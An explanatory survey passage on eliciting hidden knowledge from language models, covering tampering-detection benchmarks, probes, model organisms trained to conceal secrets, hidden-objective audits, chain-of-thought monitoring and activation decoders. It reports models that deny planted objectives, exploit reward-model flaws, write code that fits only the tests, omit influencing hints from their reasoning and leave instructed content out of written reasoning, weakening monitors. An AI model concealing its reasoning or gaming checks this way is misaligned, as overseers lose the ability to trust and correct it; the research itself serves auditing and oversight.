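The last assumption suits a reporter that only answers questions, but not the whole SmartVault, where the AI's plans can change what the camera records. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest using interpretability to give feedback on a model's internal representations as well as its outputs.

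### Experiments with tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already built small versions of the vault for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They used a short Python program in which the vault is a list containing an object called a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. A robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other lines make the program report the right shine and print "Diamond".

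Roger and colleagues trained a language model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements from the code. They then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds without giving it any true labels for the difficult cases. Each version of the dataset had two parts:

- 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that can't fake all the measurements, so the measurements match the truth.
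- 20,000 untrusted programs. In 40% of them the diamond is there and all three measurements are positive. In 10% it has gone but all three are still positive. The rest have at least one negative measurement.

The score is the AUC for telling programs with a real diamond from programs with faked measurements.

The most successful technique across the four datasets uses failed attempts at tampering. If the hardness measurement is positive and the shine measurement is negative, someone has probably tampered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish untrusted programs with such disagreements from trusted programs. They then used the probe on programs in which all three measurements were positive, hoping that successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the model.

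Real and faked diamonds produce the same measurements, so another technique removes the direction in the activations that best separates positive from negative measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted programs. The probe has to rely on the remaining information, which may include whether the diamond is really there.

The other three datasets apply the same idea to different tasks. The table also gives the models' AUC for predicting whether all the measurements would be positive.

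| Dataset | Real success | Faked success | AUC for predicting measurements | Results of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is in the list | The code fakes all three measurements | 0.93 | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story earns its target profit | The AI deceives the auditor | 0.91 | The probe for tampering did best but was far from perfect |
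| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Other edits have the same effect | 0.75 | The probe for tampering beat the simple baselines |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | A wrong program passes all its tests | 0.80 | No technique beat the simple baselines |

For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true labels. They write in their results that none of the diamond techniques came close to its performance, but their summary table lists four that did. Either way, the techniques detected some successful tampering without labels for it, so the model's activations contained information about the diamond that its predicted measurements did not reveal.

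Some features of these datasets make the problem easier than the one in the 2021 report. The code defines the diamond exactly, so there is little room for ontology mismatch. Failed tampering attempts also provide a clue that other kinds of latent knowledge may lack, which is partly why Roger and colleagues think detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting knowledge in general. They make a similar case in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, which compares detecting tampering with training a strong model on a weaker one's labels.

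The programs and stories were also fixed in advance. In the SmartVault, the AI searches for plans that the reporter approves, so it would tend to find whatever kind of tampering the reporter misses. Roger and colleagues did not test their detectors against such a search.

The failures are also hard to interpret. In the datasets on text properties and function correctness, unsuccessful tampering leaves no strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues consider unrealistic. They can't tell whether their techniques did badly there because of this or because the techniques are weak.

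## Language models with planted knowledge and the methods that recover it

Every program in the vault dataset either keeps the diamond or loses it, so researchers can check each of a detector's verdicts. They can check elicitation methods on language models in a similar way. They train a model to know a certain fact or follow a certain habit, and to keep it secret when asked. Then they apply an elicitation method and count how often it recovers the planted fact or habit. They call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice.

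The count is meaningful only if the model has the knowledge and withholds it. Researchers therefore check that the model does well on tasks that require the secret, and that asking for the secret directly rarely reveals it.

### Looking for truth without labels

An early method worked on models in which nobody had planted anything. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the researchers looked for a model's record of what is true without giving their probe any correct answers. They used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

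1. Take yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't just detect which word was added.
3. Train a linear probe to turn the activations into a probability that the text is true, by minimising the loss below.

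loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, because a probe that always answered 0.5 would otherwise have a loss of zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13.

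Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

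In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize this loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of [h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, the lowest possible, although the probe contains no information about what is true. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such property, and it doesn't predict which one a probe will find in practice.

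In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion. In another experiment, the prompts described only her general attitude, but almost half of the probes still learned what she would answer on the topic related to that attitude.

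Alice's opinions give as low a loss as the truth does. A language model has to represent what people believe to predict what they will write, so a consistent set of answers may reflect what a character believes, as with the human simulator in the SmartVault.

### Models that answer wrongly on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. They repeated this with eight base models and 12 datasets, producing 96 such "quirky" models.

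The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob, where the model gives Bob's answer. They measured the share of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth that a probe recovered, using the same formula as Garg's share of headroom.

Here the floor is the AUC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The best method, a linear probe trained with labels on questions paired with both answers, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method's AUC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and it recovered 75% of the gap.

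Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in the harder test. It recovered only 15% when it learned from all the prompts, including Bob's, although learning from unlabelled examples of every kind was supposed to be its advantage.

A probe's success also depended on its layer. Probes on middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer, while those on late layers sometimes switched to Bob's. A practitioner who picked a late layer could therefore get a probe that repeats the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of questions the probes were trained on. This method requires no labels for Bob's prompts.

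Half of these models' training required them to work out the truth, because Alice's answers depend on it. The results show that a model can keep the correct answer in its activations while giving a wrong one. A model whose training never required the correct answer might not compute it.

### Secrets that a model uses but does not state

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models that use a planted piece of information in their answers but deny having it or refuse to reveal it.

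| Family | What the model knows | How it uses the knowledge | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word, such as "gold" | It gives hints about the word | Name the word in one guess |
| Side constraint | An instruction that arrives in coded form with the user's question | It follows the instruction | Describe the instruction, with five guesses |
| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | It fits its advice to that gender | Choose between the two |

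The training examples for the Taboo and gender models never state the secret, so the models have to infer it from what the examples have in common. After training, all three families used their secrets about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their prompts, which shows that the planting worked.

The auditor is a smaller language model, because people may one day have to audit systems more capable than any model they trust. It is given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the audited model, and the output of one elicitation method. Black-box methods use only the audited model's input and output text, while white-box methods use its activations. One white-box method, the logit lens, takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step to turn them into probabilities for the next word. Others use sparse autoencoders to list the active features.

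The white-box methods clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings on ordinary questions, where the answer itself may contain clues. They gave almost no help when applied to the original models, before the secret was planted, so the signal came from the planted secret and not from the wording of the questions.

The methods ranked differently on direct requests for the secret. The best were black-box methods that make the model continue text someone else began instead of answering a question. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and on gender, where random guessing would succeed half the time. White-box methods also helped in these two settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct request without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations when it refuses. Hardly any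 method worked for direct requests on the Taboo models, although combining methods helped.

White-box methods looked much better on the Taboo models in an earlier draft. The researchers had trained those models almost entirely on examples involving the secret, which biased the activations towards it and made it unrealistically easy to find. For the current version they added ten times as many unrelated examples, so accounts based on the earlier draft can rank the methods differently.

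The test also doesn't show whether uncovering secrets like these requires special methods. The auditor saw only one exchange, and the researchers concede that a person might uncover the secrets in a longer conversation.

### Audits of hidden objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, planted a hidden objective in a language model. They taught it about invented flaws in the system that had supposedly scored its answers during training, such as a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. The model learned to exploit the flaws and to deny doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three of them found the objective.

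*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used a public copy of this model, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The method adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which is off while the model answers a user. Someone then switches it on and asks the model to review its answer. Because the adapter is off during the original answer, training it to produce frank reviews can't change how the model answers users.

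The adapter's training data came from a stronger language model, which wrote tasks with two sets of background instructions. One set was neutral and the other tempted the answering model to misbehave, for example by telling it not to upset someone whose essay it was reviewing. The stronger model then wrote frank first-person reviews of the answers, knowing which instructions had produced each one. Dietz and colleagues gave it this information because an outside reader would lack it, and they didn't want the adapter to learn to imitate an outside reader. None of the training examples contained the invented flaws.

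The table compares reviewers on a mixture of clean answers and answers that exploit one of the flaws.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The same, with the original activations unchanged | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

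The method recovered planted knowledge. The reviews often named the invented flaw, and when the researchers activated the adapter in an empty conversation, the model listed several of its habits. But the score of 96% doesn't establish that the reviews describe how the model produced a particular answer. A model that has learned the list of flaws can recognise their effects by reading the answer, as a person with the list could. The best-scoring version also reread the whole conversation with the adapter on, which changes the activations, and the version that kept the original activations did worse.

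Dietz and colleagues tried to separate the two sources of accuracy with a smaller model. Pairing answers with the wrong background instructions lowered the model's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points when it reviewed its own answers, and by 4.5 points when it had been trained and tested on another model's answers, about which it can have no inside knowledge. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning, but describe that figure as approximate.

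On a 14-billion-parameter model, the adapter classified 90.6% of cases correctly on topics it had not been trained on, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. It was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training had included them. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case the adapter has no knowledge of the falsehood to elicit.

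One planted objective can't show which methods work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters its users, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour they made four versions:

- They planted it with example conversations or with documents that describe the model as having it.
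- They then trained the model not to confess, either by giving it examples of good denials or by also penalising confessions.

The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most effective tools used another language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and the best of these raised the success rate to 58.0%. The simple versions, where the agent wrote the openings itself, made no difference. In two thirds of the runs that offered one such tool, the agent never used it.

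The effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the model had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had seen only examples of denials, but lowered it by three to four percentage points for models penalised for confessing. One tool pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty. It cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

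Sheshadri and colleagues found a "tool-to-agent gap," in which a tool produces the right evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the tests. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about code and missed the cheating. With another model, features related to AI regulation led the agent to ask about specific laws, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Three other tools did better still on that model, including one that uses a separate network to describe activations in words.

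### Hazards that a probe detects and the answers miss

These secrets were all planted, but Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for knowledge that a model had gained in ordinary training. They gave Qwen 2.5, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, 400 descriptions of patients and asked of each whether anyone needed to act. Doctors had judged that 144 of the descriptions involved a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, and that the other 256 were benign. The model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. A linear probe on its activations separated the hazards from the benign cases with an AUC of 98.2%.

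Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but they calculate it by subtracting two numbers that measure different things. The AUC (also written AUROC) depends only on how the probe ranks hazards against benign cases, so it doesn't require choosing a score that triggers an alarm. The 45.1% is the sensitivity, the share of hazards caught at one particular threshold, and is calculated without the benign cases.

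A thermometer that reads two degrees too low still ranks every patient with a fever above every patient without one, so its AUC is 100%. But a nurse who applies the usual limit of 38 °C will miss most of the fevers. Similarly, a language model might rank patients well but recommend urgent action too rarely.

The paper's data allow a fairer comparison. Qwen's answers were correct in 281 of the 400 cases (70%) and the probe was correct in 96%, a gap of 26 points. Part of that gap arose because the program used to score Qwen's answers searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%.

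There are also reasons to doubt that the probe's score measures Qwen's knowledge:

- The probe learned from several hundred cases with the doctors' verdicts, and Qwen received none. Some of the difference may come from the labels.
- A doctor had invented 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages about patients. A classifier that recognised only whether a text was invented would be right about 80% of the cases.
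- The AUC was already 96% at the first layer the researchers tested, where the network has done little processing. The words themselves may be enough to identify most hazards.

One could check the last two points by training a classifier on the text alone, which would give the kind of floor that Garg recommends. Basu and colleagues report no such comparison. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes one for a different task, recognising which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on a model's activations scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than a classifier that only counts words, so in that case the activations contain information beyond the individual words.

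*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that recover the correct sum even when the model gives a wrong one. A probe might do this by reading the two numbers from the model's activations and adding them itself. If so, it should recover the sum as reliably as it recovers the numbers, which researchers can test. The paper concludes that the evidence doesn't fully justify saying that the probes recover a clean representation of the correct answer.

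### Why the corrections failed

Basu and colleagues also tried to make the models use the information the probe had found. They used Qwen and a second model, Steerling-8B, designed to pass its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many correct detections it undid.

| Model and method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
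|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: fix the 20 features most linked to hazards at a typical level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift the activations at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift the activations at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing Steerling's medical concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Nearly all of its concepts are almost inactive at any time, and those linked to hazards are about as active when the model misses a hazard as when it catches one. The named concepts apparently play little part in the model's decisions, so this failure may be specific to a design in which most of the information bypasses the named concepts.

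For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 altered none of the verdicts. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may instead have failed to isolate the concept of a hazard, since they trained it on only these 400 cases and about 1,455 of its features were active at a time. Changing 20 features may also have been too small an edit.

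The last two methods are nearly the same. Both calculate the average difference between Qwen's activations for the hazards it caught and those it missed, then add a multiple of that difference to the activations while Qwen answers. At low strength, each method lost as many correct detections as it gained. At high strength, both helped somewhat, but the better one still left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. Even that result may be too favourable, because the researchers calculated the difference from the same cases they tested it on. The counts in the table include only hazards, so they don't show whether the altered model raised more false alarms.

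A probe can read a property that the model doesn't use, or uses only together with many others. The direction that separates hazards from benign cases is about 60 degrees from the direction that separates caught hazards from missed ones, so knowing the first doesn't reveal how to produce an alarm. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. It doesn't matter whose knowledge the probe contains, as long as this monitor works on new patients.

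Questioning a model can sometimes show, without a probe, that it failed to apply facts it could state. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a model chooses between two candidates and separately answers two questions about the facts that decide the choice. In 61% of its wrong choices, one configuration of Claude had answered both factual questions correctly.

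### What carries over to ordinary training

A method that finds planted knowledge may rely on traces left by the planting. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same habits in different ways. The three habits were mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, favouring Italian food, and repeating eight false facts about baking cakes. They used seven training methods to make 61 models with about a billion parameters each, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

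Four white-box methods gave very different results depending on how the researchers had planted the habit. No training method always produced the habits that were easiest to detect, but habits were often among the hardest to detect when the researchers had changed part of the data from the model's original training, so that the habit formed along with everything else the model was learning at that stage. Habits picked up from another model's conversations were generally much harder still to detect. Habits that arise in ordinary training probably resemble these harder cases more than the usual planted ones.

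*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that simple planted rules are easier to recover and that planting them does less damage to a model's general ability. Auditors therefore seem to do better on more capable models, but the real reason is that those models have simpler rules.

*Pando* (2026), which plants decision rules with known steps, defends such tests by arguing that a method's failures on them are a better guide to its performance on real systems than its successes. A method that struggles when the rule is simple and the researchers know it exactly is unlikely to work on a real system. This presumption is reasonable, but it may not hold when a developer trains a model to resist auditors, as in AuditBench, because that training may make the planted secret harder to find than one nobody tried to hide.

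Some commercial models provide a test without researchers having to plant any knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that their developers trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers on these subjects but occasionally give correct ones, so they must have some of the knowledge. The researchers chose 90 test questions and compiled more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's answers. They kept only facts that appeared in at least three of its 20 answers and passed a check by a different model.

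Several kinds of method that work on planted secrets also worked here. The models gave more truthful answers when they continued a text instead of replying as an assistant, when the prompt contained examples of truthful answers on other subjects, or after they were trained to be honest on unrelated subjects. The best methods also worked on much larger models, but no method removed all the falsehoods.

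A censored model could also judge whether its own answers were false nearly as well as an uncensored model could. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and needed less compute. This is the best evidence so far that the methods carry over, but Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answer truthfully, so the results may not apply to knowledge that never appears in a model's answers.

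Researchers could also build an answer key because the facts about Tiananmen Square are public. Without a key, they have to decide which examples to train a probe on. *Inside-Out* (2025) proposes using only questions the model answers correctly, and pairing each correct answer with a plausible wrong one the model also generated. If the training set included questions the model gets wrong, the probe might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer instead of which answer is right.

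The lack of an answer key matters less when a method makes a claim about a model's behavior, because that claim can be tested on the model itself. If an auditor concludes that a model is biased against AI regulation, anyone can ask the model about various laws and see whether the bias appears. Claims about the world outside the model are harder to check. If a probe indicates that a patient is in danger, someone has to examine the patient, and in the SmartVault nobody can check whether the camera image is accurate.

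When people cannot check the answer to a question, they can only rely on how well the probe did on questions they could check. Mallen and colleagues' harder test imitates this situation by training probes on easy questions and testing them on hard ones. But the researchers had the answers to the hard questions, which they needed to calculate that the best probe recovered 75% of the gap.

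## When a language model's account of its reasoning differs from its computation

When a language model is asked how it reached an answer, its reply may not describe what it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

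Inside the network, the researchers found two calculations running side by side:

- One estimates the size of the sum. It treats the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Like most people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits. It combines the table with a rough estimate, which people don't usually do, and it doesn't carry a 1 in either calculation.

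Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer 95 in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same features active. The model had therefore described a correct way to add, but not the one it used. They attribute this to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in text, but developed its own method of adding because that method produced accurate predictions. Neither process rewards an explanation for matching the calculation.

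### How the researchers traced the sum

Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one particular output and of how strongly each feature affected the others. Making one takes four steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe this "replacement model". For Claude 3.5 Haiku it has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
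2. Run the substitute on one prompt. Copy the original model's attention patterns, and add an error term wherever the substitute's activations differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, and remove those that contribute little.
4. Group features with related meanings and name the groups.

To interpret the features for addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, while one for "6 plus 9" appears as a regular grid of points.

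A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested part of this hypothesis on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a text that doesn't ask for a sum. The model predicted the year 1995. The "6 plus 9" feature was active because 1995 is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature determines the last digit.

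The graphs don't show how the model in the *Polymer* example recognises that it should add or finds the right numbers, which Lindsey and colleagues left to future work. They also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model moves information from one word to another, and nobody can interpret the error terms. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it covered a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The model could therefore be doing some carrying that the graph misses, but its explanation would still be wrong because it leaves out the rough estimate.

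### Hints that models use and don't mention

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can help the model work out the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input. But the text can still omit what determined the answer.

Researchers can test for this by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user prefers answer B. If the model chooses B only when the hint is present, the hint must have influenced it, and they can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited by Dietz and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time. Training that rewarded final answers, and so did not encourage the model to mention hints, did not raise the rate above 28%.

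In another test of this kind, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, collected about 200 questions on which Qwen 3 32B reliably changed its answer when the prompt expressed the user's preference. Its written reasoning then supported the new answer without mentioning the preference. Because they selected questions on which the answer changed, the results illustrate the omission but don't measure how common it is.

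The reasoning looked like an ordinary argument for B, so nobody could have discovered the omission from the reasoning alone. The researchers knew about the hint because they had added it, and they could remove it, but they can't do that with an influence they haven't thought of.

### Problems solved without written steps

Written reasoning is still useful for catching misbehaviour. Developers often use a second program, called a monitor, to read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this can be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends investing in the method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

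How much a model's written reasoning reveals about its computation depends partly on whether the model needs to write out the steps. A person who can multiply two long numbers mentally doesn't have to leave a record of how they did it. Researchers therefore measure how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out the steps.

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after their initial training reasoned better without written steps. Some changes to the network's architecture also helped. So training a model to predict better can also increase how much it reasons without putting the reasoning into words.

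OpenAI also measured how well models can control their written reasoning, and found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. It calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives some of the figures. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

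The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures on how often models do the same in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

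A monitor can no longer assume that hard reasoning will appear in the text, because a model may be able to solve the problem without writing out its steps. But these results don't show that models give false accounts more often, since a model with this ability might still write down its real steps.

### Training a second model to read activations

Another way to get a description in words is to train a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activations. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 under the name LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples of three kinds:

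- Questions about instructions the first model had received, such as to adopt a certain personality. For "What is the assistant's tone?", the right answer might be "Formal and professional".
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations the decoder receives.

The decoder starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains the question and a placeholder for each activation vector. After the second layer, the researchers add the vector v to the decoder's own activation h at the placeholder:

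h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

This rescales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different layers have a suitable strength. Training takes fairly little compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it took ten hours on one high-end processor.

Every training example has a known answer, because the researchers have the text that produced the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the decoders on harder cases with known answers, including models in which Cywiński and colleagues had planted secrets. A decoder named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations, and described the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It had never been trained on activations from such models. On three of four tasks, the decoders did at least as well as the best method of any kind.

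### When the decoder supplies the answer

A fluent answer may come from the activations, the text near them, or what the decoder already knows. Jakkli and colleagues call the second of these "text inversion". About 600,000 of the training examples ask for nearby words, so the decoder learns to reconstruct text from activations. It can then answer from that text, as any reader could.

To separate these sources, Jakkli and colleagues found identical text in different situations. They gave a model 25 geometry problems and similar tasks, each in two versions, one complete and one missing necessary information. The model's reasoning on both versions contained neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to". The decoder had to judge from the activations at 54 of these phrases whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and never correctly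 identified the missing information. The test assumes that the activations at these phrases show whether information is missing, which a probe could check.

In another test, the decoder had to predict the answers to sums from a model's activations before the model wrote anything. It kept predicting "10" and "12", even when the right answer was −8369. Jakkli and colleagues caution that the right answer may have ranked high among the decoder's candidates.

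The decoder's own knowledge caused a different problem. A decoder made from one of the censored Chinese models contains the same suppressed facts as that model. On some prompts, it revealed more without any activations than with them. Its training had apparently weakened the censorship, so its answers came from its own weights.

The decoders did get some information from the activations. The table compares the decoders with a language model that saw only the text at the same positions.

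| Task | Decoder | Language model with the text only |
|---|---|---|
| Say what kind of change in reasoning is coming (15 questions with four options) | 66% | 47% |
| Predict the next token (F1) | 38% | 30% |
| Recover the previous token (F1) | 45% | 20% |

On 15 questions, the difference in the first row is only three answers. The decoder gave a better result when researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate. It detected the change while the model's text still looked almost normal. But 49.4% of the decoder's answers on a range of reasoning problems were vague or generic, which makes them hard to refute. A later version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, adds that decoders invent details when pressed to be specific.

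Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful to the decoder. They had another language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations from that part. With this and other changes, the decoder's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. The decoder still often made things up, and even with extra training on specific tasks, it never beat a simple linear probe.

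They also argue that some earlier scores were too low because the decoders tended to answer "No" to everything. On one task, a decoder was right half the time, but its AUC was 0.83. That tendency can't fully explain the results of Jakkli and colleagues, who reported an AUC of only 0.60 for detecting answers influenced by the user.

Asking a decoder the same question several times helps filter out guesses. In a test with secret words, the decoder was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, of which 94.3% were right, so only about 18 of every 100 original cases passed the filter with a correct answer. The filter also doesn't catch consistent mistakes, so a decoder that answers "10" to every sum would pass.

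### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

All these decoders learn from questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such answers by training two models together. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activation. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

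1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A paragraph can score well without being true or even readable. To encourage readable text, the researchers first trained the models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a certain point in a text, so these first examples were plausible guesses. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the paragraphs or translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The paragraphs also did better on tests with known answers as training went on, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

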